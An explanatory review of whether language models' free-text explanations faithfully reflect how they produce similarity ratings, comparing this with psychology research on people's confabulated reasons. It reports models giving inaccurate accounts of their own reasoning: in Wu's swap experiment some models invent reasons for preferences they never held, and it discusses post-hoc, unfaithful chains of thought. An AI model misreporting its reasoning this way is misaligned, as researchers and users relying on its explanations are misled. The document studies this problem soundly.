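# Reliability of Free-Text Explanations as Accounts of Model Judgements

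## What a rating with an explanation is, and what would make the explanation faithful

A large language model is a program that continues text. Researchers can ask it, as psychologists ask people, to rate how similar two things are on a fixed scale and explain why. The number it gives is a similarity rating, and the reasons it gives in ordinary sentences are a free-text explanation, or explanation for short. Researchers collect explanations to learn what went into the rating, which the number alone doesn't show, but an explanation may be plausible and still have little to do with how the model produced the number.

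Suppose a researcher prompts a model to rate how similar a dolphin and a sea lion are, from 0 to 100. The model outputs 80, with the explanation that this is mainly because both are mammals. What can a reader conclude from that explanation?

A researcher can certainly learn from the explanation that dolphins and sea lions are mammals, and probably that this model tends to mention mammals when given these two animals and this wording. But the researcher wants to know whether the fact that both are mammals raised the rating, and raised it more than their flippers, diet of fish or life in the sea did. The comparison matters because the word "chiefly" ranks the causes. The explanation alone does not establish this. How far to believe it depends first on how the model produced the rating and the explanation.

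### How the model produces the two outputs

*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), describes text generation as a loop. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In the book's example, after "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. The software draws one token according to these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities from the longer text. GPT, Claude and Llama all work this way, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that each prediction depends only on earlier tokens.

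In the dolphin example, the model might give "80" a probability of 0.4 after the question, "75" a probability of 0.3, and other numbers smaller probabilities. If the model samples 80, that number becomes part of the text, and the model computes every word of the explanation from both the question and the 80. The explanation did not exist when the model produced the number, so it cannot have caused the number. An explanation written after the judgement is called a post-hoc explanation.

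A researcher can also ask for the reasons first. With *x* for the question, *r* for the rating and *e* for the explanation, the formulas that Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, gives for the two orders come to this:

Rating first: *r* ~ *p*(*r* | *x*), then *e* ~ *p*(*e* | *x*, *r*)

Explanation first: *e* ~ *p*(*e* | *x*), then *r* ~ *p*(*r* | *x*, *e*)

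The sign "~" means "drawn from" and the upright bar means "given". *e* affects the draw of *r* only in the bottom line, which is why asking for reasons first can change the rating. A chain of thought is text that a model writes before its answer and that can therefore affect the answer. Many recent models write one even when not asked, so a single reply may contain a chain of thought, then a number, then a post-hoc explanation that draws on both.

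A model may not have settled on an answer before one is sampled. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment that showed language models ten numbered options and instructed them to choose one secretly. Every run had the same transcript at that point, and hence the same internal state, so that state could not contain a particular choice that differed between runs. Yet the later answers were scattered over the ten options, and the explanations followed whichever answer had come out. That choice was arbitrary, and a model has far more to go on when it rates dolphins and sea lions. But the difference between 75 and 80 may well be arbitrary in the same way, in which case a reason for 80 rather than 75 is offered for a random result.

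A model can even give reasons for a judgement it never made. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifteen models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, choose the better of two chatbot responses, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other one and asked it to elaborate. Most models usually caught the swap. Nine accepted the false report in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six in between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 called a response "unhelpful and repetitive", then praised it for being focused and clear after being told that it had preferred that response.

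A post-hoc explanation can still be informative, because it may draw on the same internal computation as the number. While a model computes the probabilities for the number, it produces large arrays of intermediate values, called activations, at every position in the text, and later positions can use the activations of earlier ones. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a case of this, though for a different kind of score, in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* Their main model, Gemma 3 27B, answered trivia questions and then stated how confident it was. The researchers replaced the activations at the line break directly after the answer with those from a question where the model had been unsure. The stated confidence fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. The model had evidently stored some evaluation of its answer before stating its confidence, and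 then used that evaluation to produce the stated confidence.

This seems to conflict with a common argument against explanations, which looks too strong when stated without qualification. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that language models have no access to the processes that generate their outputs, so genuine introspection is unlikely. The dispute is about privileged access, meaning information a model has about its own workings that an outside observer of its behaviour lacks. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) found some ability to recall earlier internal states, greatest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, but called it "highly unreliable and context-dependent". A confidence report is also far simpler than a list of reasons. An explanation can therefore draw on the computation behind a judgement, but nobody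 should assume that a given explanation did.

Putting the explanation first does not guarantee that it shaped the rating either. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five small models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, and trained a simple classifier to predict each model's answer from its activations just before the chain of thought began. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored above 0.9 on most tasks. It did worst on logical deduction (0.69 to 0.88), the task where writing out the reasoning improved accuracy most. Rating the similarity of two familiar animals seems more like the easy questions, where the classifier could mostly predict the answer in advance.

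However, an answer can be readable without being settled, a 2026 paper's warning in its title, *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. For example, Cox and colleagues' classifier was almost perfect on questions about anachronisms, yet each of the five models changed more than half of its answers when they substituted a misleading chain of thought.

### True of the animals, false of the model

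The vocabulary here comes largely from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects "the true reasoning process of the model". An explanation can have either without the other.

Suppose the model actually chose 80 because dolphins and sea lions both live in the sea and often appear together in writing about aquariums. The sentence about mammals would still be correct and plausible, but it would be a false account of why the model chose that number. Conversely, if a model based its rating on the mistaken information that both animals are fish, and wrote "chiefly because both are fish", its explanation would be faithful but implausible.

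Training on human writing gives us a particular reason to expect the first kind of error. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component, trained on explanations that people wrote, produces a text to go with each decision. Such training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. A modern language model uses one network for both jobs, but it also learned from human writing, in which people often say "both are mammals" about a dolphin and a sea lion. The model would probably produce that phrase whether or not the property affected its rating.

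The difference between a plausible explanation and a faithful one matters more in some uses than in others. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. A researcher who reads explanations to learn what a model takes into account has a similar problem with lower stakes, because there seems to be less reason to check an explanation when it sounds more sensible.

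### Three claims in one sentence

A reader of the dolphin sentence can easily accept three different claims at once.

A faithful explanation should fit the number it accompanies. "Both are mammals" fits a rating of 80, and "they have almost nothing in common" does not. Researchers can check this by reading ratings and explanations side by side over many pairs, without intervening on the model. A misfit is evidence against the explanation, but a fit is only weak evidence for it, since a model that computes its explanation from the number 80 will tend to write something suitable for an 80. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for chains of thought, accordingly has separate measurements for consistency, meaning whether the reasoning and the answer take the same stance, and influence, meaning whether altered reasoning changes what follows.

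Another claim is that the explanation names factors that affected the number. Testing this requires changing a factor and checking whether the number changes. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) defines faithfulness in terms of such factors, as the difference between the concepts an explanation implies were influential and the concepts that actually were. It identifies the latter by giving the model counterfactual inputs, which are versions of the input with one or more details changed. In an example from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a model assesses two patients for heart disease. The patients differ only in age and the model's answers differ, so age made the difference, and a faithful explanation should mention it. The paper's test assumes that reading a faithful explanation should make an observer better at predicting the model's answers on related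 inputs. Researchers call the success of such predictions simulatability.

These tests are hard to apply to similarity ratings because the relevant properties may not appear in the question. A researcher can edit a patient's age in a description, but a question about a dolphin and a sea lion doesn't mention that both are mammals. The model supplies that fact from what it learned in training. The researcher can only swap an animal, which changes several properties at once. Replacing the sea lion with a shark, for example, removes the whiskers and the habit of lying on rocks as well as the shared property of being a mammal. Separating one property from the others requires ratings of several well-chosen pairs.

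The most demanding claim is that the explanation describes the model's internal steps. In this example, that would mean the model represented both animals as mammals before giving the rating of 80, and that this representation raised the rating. Only studies that read or alter the activations can test this directly. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argued that the existing tests of faithfulness, including those that edit the input, measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. They regard such consistency as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because the calculations behind the answer and the explanation may differ and need not even use the same parts of the network. This seems right about internal steps, but it goes too far about what influences the rating. If a rating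 drops whenever a researcher replaces a mammal with a non-mammal and keeps the rest the same, the researcher has learned something about what affects the rating, even if the internal steps remain unknown.

A faithful description of the internal steps need not include every calculation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask for an account that identifies the causally important factors and correctly describes how they relate. They break this into four conditions. Each stated step must be causally relevant, so that replacing it with its negation would change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the stated reasons and not on unstated ones. The account must be complete and disclose every critical cause. It should also be sound by ordinary standards of reasoning, although they concede that this is not strictly required, since a model can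 itself reason badly.

These conditions were written for chains of thought, and the test for relevance does not work for post-hoc explanations, because negating "both are mammals" cannot change a rating of 80 that has already been given. Completeness still applies, but whether it belongs in the definition is disputed. According to *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), an explanation is a compressed account that cannot reasonably be expected to include every influence, so a missing factor may make it incomplete rather than unfaithful. Because the dolphin sentence includes the word "chiefly", it is incomplete but harmless if the shared class influenced the rating most and the sea only a little, and wrong if the sea had the larger influence.

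### Why every test uses a stand-in

The simplest test would be to compare the explanation with what the model did, but this is difficult. If a model is openly published, a researcher can print every activation behind the rating of 80, but the activations are a huge set of unlabelled numbers. Any statement about mammals drawn from them is an interpretation that also needs checking. With many commercial models, outsiders cannot see the activations at all.

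Human judges cannot solve this problem. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to grade its explanations would not need them, and that for the same reason there is no set of correct explanations to grade against. People grade plausibility instead. Measuring whether explanations are useful does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the system relied on.

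Researchers measure something observable and argue that it correlates with faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind such arguments, without endorsing them. The first is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently.

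All of these assumptions look doubtful for similarity ratings. Two models can both rate a pair of animals at 80, one because both are mammals and the other because both live in the sea. The contributions of these features are not independent either, since being mammals may matter a great deal when comparing two sea animals, where it distinguishes them from fish, but very little when comparing a dolphin and a bat. Herrewijnen and colleagues add objections specific to language models. The same model can give different outputs to the same input across runs, and removing a comma can change an answer. A model may also still predict a review's sentiment after a researcher has deleted every word that expressed it, presumably because the model relies on what it learned in training.

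Jacovi and Goldberg still considered testing worthwhile, but proposed asking how faithful explanations are, for which models and tasks, and in which regions of the input. An explanation is an approximation and loses information by definition, so anyone who looks for a case where it departs from the model's reasoning will eventually find one, and calling it "not faithful" on that basis is uninformative. The researcher with the dolphin would therefore need to collect many pairs of ratings and explanations and check where the stated reasons correspond to the ratings. They may do so for animals but not for occupations or moral offences, for example.

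## Psychological studies of the reasons people give for their judgements

Psychologists collected ratings and explanations from people long before anyone asked language models for them. They usually add an empty text box after a numerical question, with a request such as "Please explain your response". To analyse the answers, they sort them into categories and compare the categories with the numbers. Dewitt, Liefgreen and colleagues (2025) give a procedure for this in *Please explain your response*, partly because many researchers collect such text but never analyse it, or only print a few quotations.

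### Collecting and coding the explanations

The guide puts the text box after the number, preferably on a separate page that reminds participants of their answer, so the explanations are post-hoc. Dewitt and colleagues prefer this order because writing out reasons first may change the judgement. In unpublished data from one of them, 5.1 per cent of 99 people solved a simple probability problem under ordinary conditions. Among 60 others, who had brief training in thinking aloud and had to write out their reasoning before answering, 16.7 per cent solved it. The training may account for some of that difference. Even expecting to explain a judgement might affect it, but people who don't expect the text box may put less effort into their explanations. The guide leaves researchers to decide whether to tell participants about the box in advance.

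One researcher then reads all the explanations and develops codes, or categories of reasons. Five to ten are usually enough. For pairs of animals, the codes might include "same biological class" and "same habitat", and one explanation could receive both. Any explanation the researcher can't confidently place within about ten seconds goes into "unclassified/other", along with answers like "It just felt right". Once the codes are final, the researcher applies them again to every explanation.

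The coder should not see the participants' ratings while coding their explanations. A coder who knows that a participant gave a rating of 80 may read a vague sentence as a reason for high similarity, and any later correlation between codes and ratings would partly reflect that knowledge. A second person codes the same explanations independently, using written definitions. The second coder is often a student who hopes to become an author of the paper, so the guide recommends explicitly inviting them to argue. The two coders discuss each disagreement for about a minute, and put the explanation in "unclassified/other" if they still disagree. They publish their original codes as well as the final ones.

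Dewitt and colleagues would not use a language model as the second coder, because a researcher could keep adjusting the prompt until the model's codes matched the first coder's. For very large datasets, they accept using a model to apply codes that two people have already checked, as long as both check a new sample of the model's work.

The running example is a study of whether 363 people treated a person's detention as a sign of guilt. When the detention had no explanation, 54.9 per cent of participants wrote something that the coders classed as "guilt more likely", compared with only 8.4 per cent when it had one. The coders initially agreed on at least 97 per cent of cases for every code. That agreement is impressive, but it shows only that the two coders found the same reasons in the text. Those reasons could still be unfaithful accounts of how participants reached their judgements.

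Psychologists call making up reasons without realising it "confabulation". Dewitt and colleagues think their field exaggerates this danger, since experiments in which some people confabulate do not show that everyone always does. Their participants answer anonymously from home, and many readily write "I don't know" or "I went with my gut". Their guide therefore treats a stated reason as approximately true unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. It gives little weight to omissions, because people write only a sentence or two and leave out what seems obvious.

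### Four identical pairs of stockings

Much of the suspicion about the reasons people give for their judgements goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). In one of its studies, 52 passers-by looked at four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but no one mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the interviewer asked directly whether position had affected their choice, almost all of them denied it.

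People also reported influences that had not occurred. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Cutting a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the extract. Yet 86 per cent of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who had read the version without it predicted that it would have much the same effect.

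Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for reasons consider what would plausibly cause such a judgement, rather than remembering how they reached it. They use theories of behaviour that they share with others in their culture. For example, people would consider the knit of a stocking a plausible reason for liking it, but not its place on a table. On this account, an explanation is accurate when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

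Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Participants read a woman's application for a job as a crisis counsellor and rated her on four qualities. The researchers varied five details, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Participants then said how much each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the application estimated how details of that kind would affect such ratings. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

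| Rating | Participants' reports and actual effects | Participants' reports and observers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate only about intelligence, where most people know what ought to matter. The observers were just as accurate there, with a correlation of 0.98 between their estimates and the actual effects. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's estimate. This is a test for what this report calls privileged access.

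This evidence is weaker than its reputation suggests. Each correlation in the table compares averages for only five details, and a later reanalysis of the same data concluded that participants did have some access to their reasons. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that something else may have mattered more to them than the factor being studied. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical readings of the stocking study are wrong about what introspection should be able to detect. For example, position might have made the last pair look sheerer. Someone who then said "this one is sheerer" would be wrong about the stockings but perhaps right about what they had noticed and acted on.

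The stocking study also shows only a pattern across a group. Some people who picked the right-most pair would have picked the same pair in any position, so the researchers could not show that any particular person's explanation was false.

### Reasons for a choice the person did not make

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it.

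Participants noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 swapped trials, or 13 per cent. Adding the swaps they identified in interviews afterwards raised this to at most 26 per cent. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice "choice blindness". Of the participants who noticed nothing, 84 per cent said they would have noticed such a swap.

Some explanations referred to features that only the substituted face had, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said that they liked her dark hair. Such an explanation cannot be faithful to the original choice. Others still described the original face, for example by praising the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph now in the participant's hand. Raters who did not know which trials involved a swap found the two sets of explanations equally detailed, emotional and confident. These qualities are therefore poor evidence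 that an explanation is faithful. (Most of the language models in Wu's similar test usually caught the swap.)

Inattention probably doesn't explain the result. In a smaller computer version of the experiment, eye-tracking showed that people looked at the faces before and after choosing, but they still missed most swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* reports that many participants in later experiments also missed the swaps when researchers accounted for attention, engagement and social effects.

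Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that people routinely make up reasons for their real choices too, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Participants handed a photograph they hadn't chosen could answer by looking at it and describing something attractive. It is hard to know how often people come up with reasons this way when nobody has switched what they chose.

### Asking about what was in attention

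Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied to the sceptics with a theory of which reports to trust. They argued that people can report information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report the intermediate result 315, which they had to keep in mind. They cannot report how they retrieved the fact that 3 plus 4 is 7, because they do not attend to any steps in the retrieval. If a researcher asks later, the person will have forgotten some of the information. If the researcher asks about something the person never attended to, the person can only infer an answer, and may well use the general theories that Nisbett and Wilson describe.

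The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results. Ericsson and Simon would not expect shoppers to report an effect of position that they had never noticed. They object mainly to the questions. Some studies asked people why they had behaved differently from the average participant, or how they would have reacted to a different text, which people cannot answer by remembering their own thinking. They also blame the delay between judgement and question, but this is unconvincing for the stockings study, where the interviewer asked for reasons as soon as people had chosen.

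Ericsson and Simon cite experiments in which reports did match behaviour. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. This is an easy case, however, because they had already put the sorting rule into words. For decisions more generally, *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision were usually more informative than reports made afterwards.

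This seems to count against putting the text box after the number. But Ericsson and Simon distinguish thinking aloud, which may slow people down a little, from explaining, which makes them attend to additional information and so can change what they do. Asking for an explanation first might therefore make the explanation more faithful, but also change the judgement from the one people would otherwise have made.

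### Why similarity is a hard case

People rating similarity usually have no stated rule to report. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) begins with an objection from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1972 called similarity "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Goodman argued that because any two things share countless properties and differ in countless others, a claim of similarity is meaningless until someone says in what respects the things are similar. Once they have, he argued, calling the things similar adds nothing. For example, if Mary says that John is similar to Bill, a listener may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players.

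Medin and colleagues accept that the respects matter but deny that they are arbitrary. They argue that comparing two things itself helps determine the respects, in ways that psychologists can study. People agree fairly well in their similarity ratings, but the respects vary with the context and the person. In one experiment they describe, people rated a snake and a raccoon as much more similar when the researcher mentioned pets. A typical five-year-old who hears that a cloud is like a sponge says that both are round and fluffy, while a typical adult says that both hold water and give it back later.

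An explanation of a similarity rating might therefore report the respects that the person used. But when asked for reasons, the person can compare the two things again and may use different respects. For example, a person can find true statements to support either a high or a low rating of a dolphin and a sea lion. Someone who rated them at 80 can write that both are mammals, and someone who rated them at 30 can write that only the sea lion comes ashore and has fur.

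This makes errors harder to catch than in the earlier experiments. Anyone who said that one pair of stockings had a finer knit was wrong, because the pairs were identical, and dark hair could not have been the reason for choosing a blonde woman. People rating similarity can nearly always mention a true and relevant way in which the items are alike or different, whether or not it affected their rating. Some likenesses and differences may also be hard to put into words. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people overlook the influence of posture and tone of voice because they have few words for them, and the overall shape of an animal may be similarly hard to describe.

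### What carries over to language models

The coding procedure applies to model explanations with little change, because it deals with text and the people who read it. Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers also applies. If an outsider who knows only the question can guess what influenced a model's ratings as accurately as the model's explanations state it, the explanations' accuracy is not evidence that the model has privileged access to those influences.

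The guide's presumption in favour of stated reasons does not extend to models. Following Ericsson and Simon, Dewitt and colleagues expect an accurate report from a participant who has insight into the process, makes the effort to introspect and chooses to be honest. Fair pay and a friendly, anonymous survey may help with effort and honesty, but they cannot give participants insight. Researchers can at least argue that some of a person's relevant thoughts were conscious, but they would need separate evidence that a model's explanation draws on the computation behind its rating.

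Ericsson and Simon's advice to collect reports during the task depends on how human short-term memory works, so it may not be a reason to prefer a model's chain of thought to a post-hoc explanation. Cox and colleagues' experiment suggested that a model's computation need not pass through the text it writes. Delay also affects a model differently, because its earlier activations remain available.

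One part of this research is easier with models, because a researcher can give a model two versions of a question in separate conversations, so that it sees each without the other, and compare its explanation with its own ratings rather than with an average over other people. Nisbett and Wilson did not have this option, because they could not expect a fresh judgement from someone who had already seen the same stockings in a different order.

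## What similarity ratings show without any explanation

A researcher can learn about a model's judgements from the ratings alone by choosing pairs that differ in known ways and seeing how the ratings change. The results can then support or contradict an explanation. This works only if the ratings are stable enough for the differences between them to be meaningful, which depends partly on how the researcher collects them.

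### Collecting the ratings

Researchers typically get a similarity rating from a model by naming two items, describing a scale and asking for a number. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compare colours, sounds and tastes in this way, on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). Each prompt also showed three pairs with ratings that people had given, then a new pair with the rating left blank. The examples ensured that the models answered with a number. Every prompt used the same three examples, so that the prompts contained very few of the human ratings that the models' answers would be compared with.

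One reply is only one draw from the model's probabilities. Marjieh and colleagues therefore collected ten ratings of each pair and averaged them. A researcher who can see the probabilities has another option, the probability-weighted rating, which multiplies each possible number by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose that on a seven-point scale a model gives 5 a probability of 0.2, 6 a probability of 0.5 and 7 a probability of 0.3:

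(5 × 0.2) + (6 × 0.5) + (7 × 0.3) = 6.1

If another pair has probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 for the same numbers, its weighted rating is 5.9. The most likely answer is 6 for both pairs, so only the weighted rating distinguishes them. *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (Conde, González and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-4o and several smaller models rate single words for qualities such as concreteness, and found that weighted ratings generally agreed with people's ratings better than the most likely answers did.

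Weighted ratings still vary a little. In *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), five repeats of a request to score research quality gave weighted scores between 3.08 and 3.18. If the model writes a chain of thought first, the probabilities apply only to that chain, so the researcher still needs repeated runs.

### Four pairs of animals

Suppose the model that rated a dolphin and a sea lion at 80 also rates the dolphin's similarity to three other animals. The numbers are invented.

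| Dolphin compared with | Same class | Same habitat | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea lion | Yes | Yes | 80 |
| Cow | Yes | No | 35 |
| Shark | No | Yes | 65 |
| Sparrow | No | No | 15 |

Sharing a habitat raises the rating by 45 points when the other animal is a mammal (80 − 35) and by 50 when it isn't (65 − 15), an average of 47.5. Sharing a class raises it by 15 points when the other animal lives in the sea (80 − 65) and by 20 when it doesn't (35 − 15), an average of 17.5. This conflicts with the explanation that the rating was 80 "chiefly because both are mammals", since habitat seems to have mattered almost three times as much as class.

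However, the pairs also differ in other ways, such as shape. A shark has a streamlined body and fins like a dolphin's, while a cow and a sparrow do not. The model may have rated the shark highly because of its shape. If so, the calculation attributes an effect of shape to habitat. It also understates the importance of class, because the shark looks more like a dolphin than the sea lion does.

The choice of animal could change the conclusion. If the researcher uses a jellyfish instead of a shark, and the model rates it at 20, the average effect of habitat falls to 25 points and that of class rises to 40, so the explanation now looks right. The jellyfish is no fairer a choice than the shark, since it differs from a dolphin in many ways besides its class. The comparison between habitat and class depends entirely on two ratings, because the average effect of habitat minus that of class always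 equals the rating of the sea animal that isn't a mammal minus the rating of the cow (with the shark, 47.5 − 17.5 = 65 − 35).

A researcher with hundreds of pairs can separate the factors statistically. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this with people's ratings of 500 pairs of chatbot responses, where similar meaning and similar form often go together. Similarity of meaning still had a correlation of 0.71 with overall similarity after the analysis controlled for similarity of form. The same method could separate class from habitat and body shape, but it can only control for factors that the researcher measured.

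### Tversky's account and the order of the pair

The calculation above counts only what the animals share. The psychologist Amos Tversky proposed in 1977 that differences count too. As *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) describes it, Tversky's contrast model treats similarity as a weighted combination of the features that two items share and the features that only one of them has:

similarity of *a* to *b* = θ × (shared features) − α × (features of *a* only) − β × (features of *b* only)

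The Greek letters are weights, and each bracket is the total importance of the features in it. On this account, "both are mammals" can explain only why the rating was as high as it was. Something else, perhaps the sea lion's fur, kept it below 100.

The model also predicts that order can matter. Suppose North Korea and China share features worth 10, North Korea has 4 of its own and China has 12, because people know more about China. Let θ be 1, α be 0.5 and β be 0.25. The similarity of North Korea to China is then 10 − 2 − 3 = 5, but the similarity of China to North Korea is 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. The results differ because the first country's own features have more weight than the second's. Tversky was arguing against theories that represent items as points in space, with similar items close together. The distance between two points is the same in both directions, so these theories cannot easily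 explain why order would matter.

Tversky and Itamar Gati tested this by asking two groups of people to rate the similarity of 21 pairs of countries from 0 to 20, with each pair's order reversed between the groups. Ratings were higher when the less prominent country came first. Uprety, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Context Effects in Similarity Judgements in Large Language Models*, repeated the study with eight models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3. They tested each model with three wordings and four settings of temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, making 96 combinations. They looked for combinations that showed the human order effect when each order had its own prompt, but no significant difference when one prompt contained both orders.

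The researchers report that nine combinations met both conditions, although their table lists only eight. Either count is weak evidence that models share the human effect. They used a 5 per cent significance threshold and do not report correcting for the number of tests, so about five of the 96 combinations would show an order effect even if order made no difference. GPT-4 appears in the table with only one wording at one temperature. Three of the eight listed combinations asked "how similar are" the two countries. This wording doesn't clearly make either country the subject of the comparison, so Tversky's account gives less reason to expect an order effect.

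A researcher who wants to interpret explanations can check whether order affects the ratings by asking about each pair in both orders, in separate conversations. They don't need to know whether models have this effect in general.

### Comparing a model's ratings with people's

Researchers often ask whether a model's ratings resemble those of people. Thirty items form 435 pairs, so the model's ratings fill a table with 435 separate entries, and people's average ratings fill another. The researcher lists the entries of both tables in the same order and calculates the correlation between the lists. Marjieh and colleagues did this for six kinds of sensory judgement:

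| Judgement | Model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Spoken consonants | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre of instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

These correlations should be compared with how well people agree with one another. The correlation for consonants looks modest, but the estimated correlation between two halves of the human group was only 0.63 for consonants, compared with 0.95 for pitch.

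Several kinds of information can lead to similar ratings, so a model can agree closely with people while using different information from them, and high agreement does not show what the model based its ratings on. When Marjieh and colleagues described colours to GPT-4 with the codes that web pages use, its ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's. The correlation was 0.79 with colour names, 0.77 with images of the colours, and still 0.53 with lists of words that people associated with each colour.

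*Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023) tested whether different tasks reveal the same similarities. It used 30 items, half of them tools and half reptiles or amphibians. In one task, people listed features of each item and checked which features applied to which items. In another, they chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last, they rated all 435 pairs for similarity from 1 to 7. The study turned the results of each task into a map with similar items close together, then measured how much of the variation in distances on one map could be accounted for by another.

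People's maps agreed well, at 96 per cent for features and choices, 84 per cent for features and ratings, and 72 per cent for choices and ratings. GPT-3's feature lists also matched the three human maps well, accounting for 78 to 89 per cent of the variation. But its pair ratings accounted for only 32 per cent of the variation in people's feature map, 14 per cent in their choice map and 51 per cent in their rating map. They also accounted for less than half of the variation in GPT-3's other maps.

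An explanation is more like a list of features than a similarity rating. GPT-3 could evidently list sensible features of a turtle and a lizard and then give a rating that did not reflect them, which is a good reason not to infer one from the other.

GPT-3 dates from 2020, and newer models give more human-like ratings. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026), five models and 20 people rated 766 words on ten dimensions, and similarities calculated from the ratings were closer to people's for GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3 than for GPT-3.5. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, included similarity ratings of sentence pairs among other kinds of score. The average rating from six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed closely with the average from 12 people, at between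 0.88 and 0.93 depending on the scale. (Their measure also requires the numbers themselves to match, so it is stricter than an ordinary correlation.)

Training a model to follow instructions also seems to help. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) collected 35,000 choices from each of 77 openly available models about which of two things was more similar to a third. Models with this training agreed significantly better with people, while size had only a limited influence. However, each of these newer studies draws its main results from one kind of task, so those results don't show whether a current model's ratings match its own feature lists.

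### Ratings and what lies beneath them

Two recent studies compared models with people in more than one way, and they appear at first to disagree. *Cat, Rat, Meow* (Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 openly available models on choices between words rather than ratings, such as whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". The study compared people's majority answer with the models' written answers and with the word whose internal activations were closer to those for "cat".

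The activations matched people's choices well even in small models, but the written answers did so only in larger ones. In the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, activations from the best layer agreed with people on 80 per cent of questions, while the written answers agreed on 44 per cent. In the 7-billion-parameter version, both agreed on 79 per cent. The average person agreed with the majority 82 per cent of the time. A small model's activations can therefore contain information about similarity that its written answers leave out.

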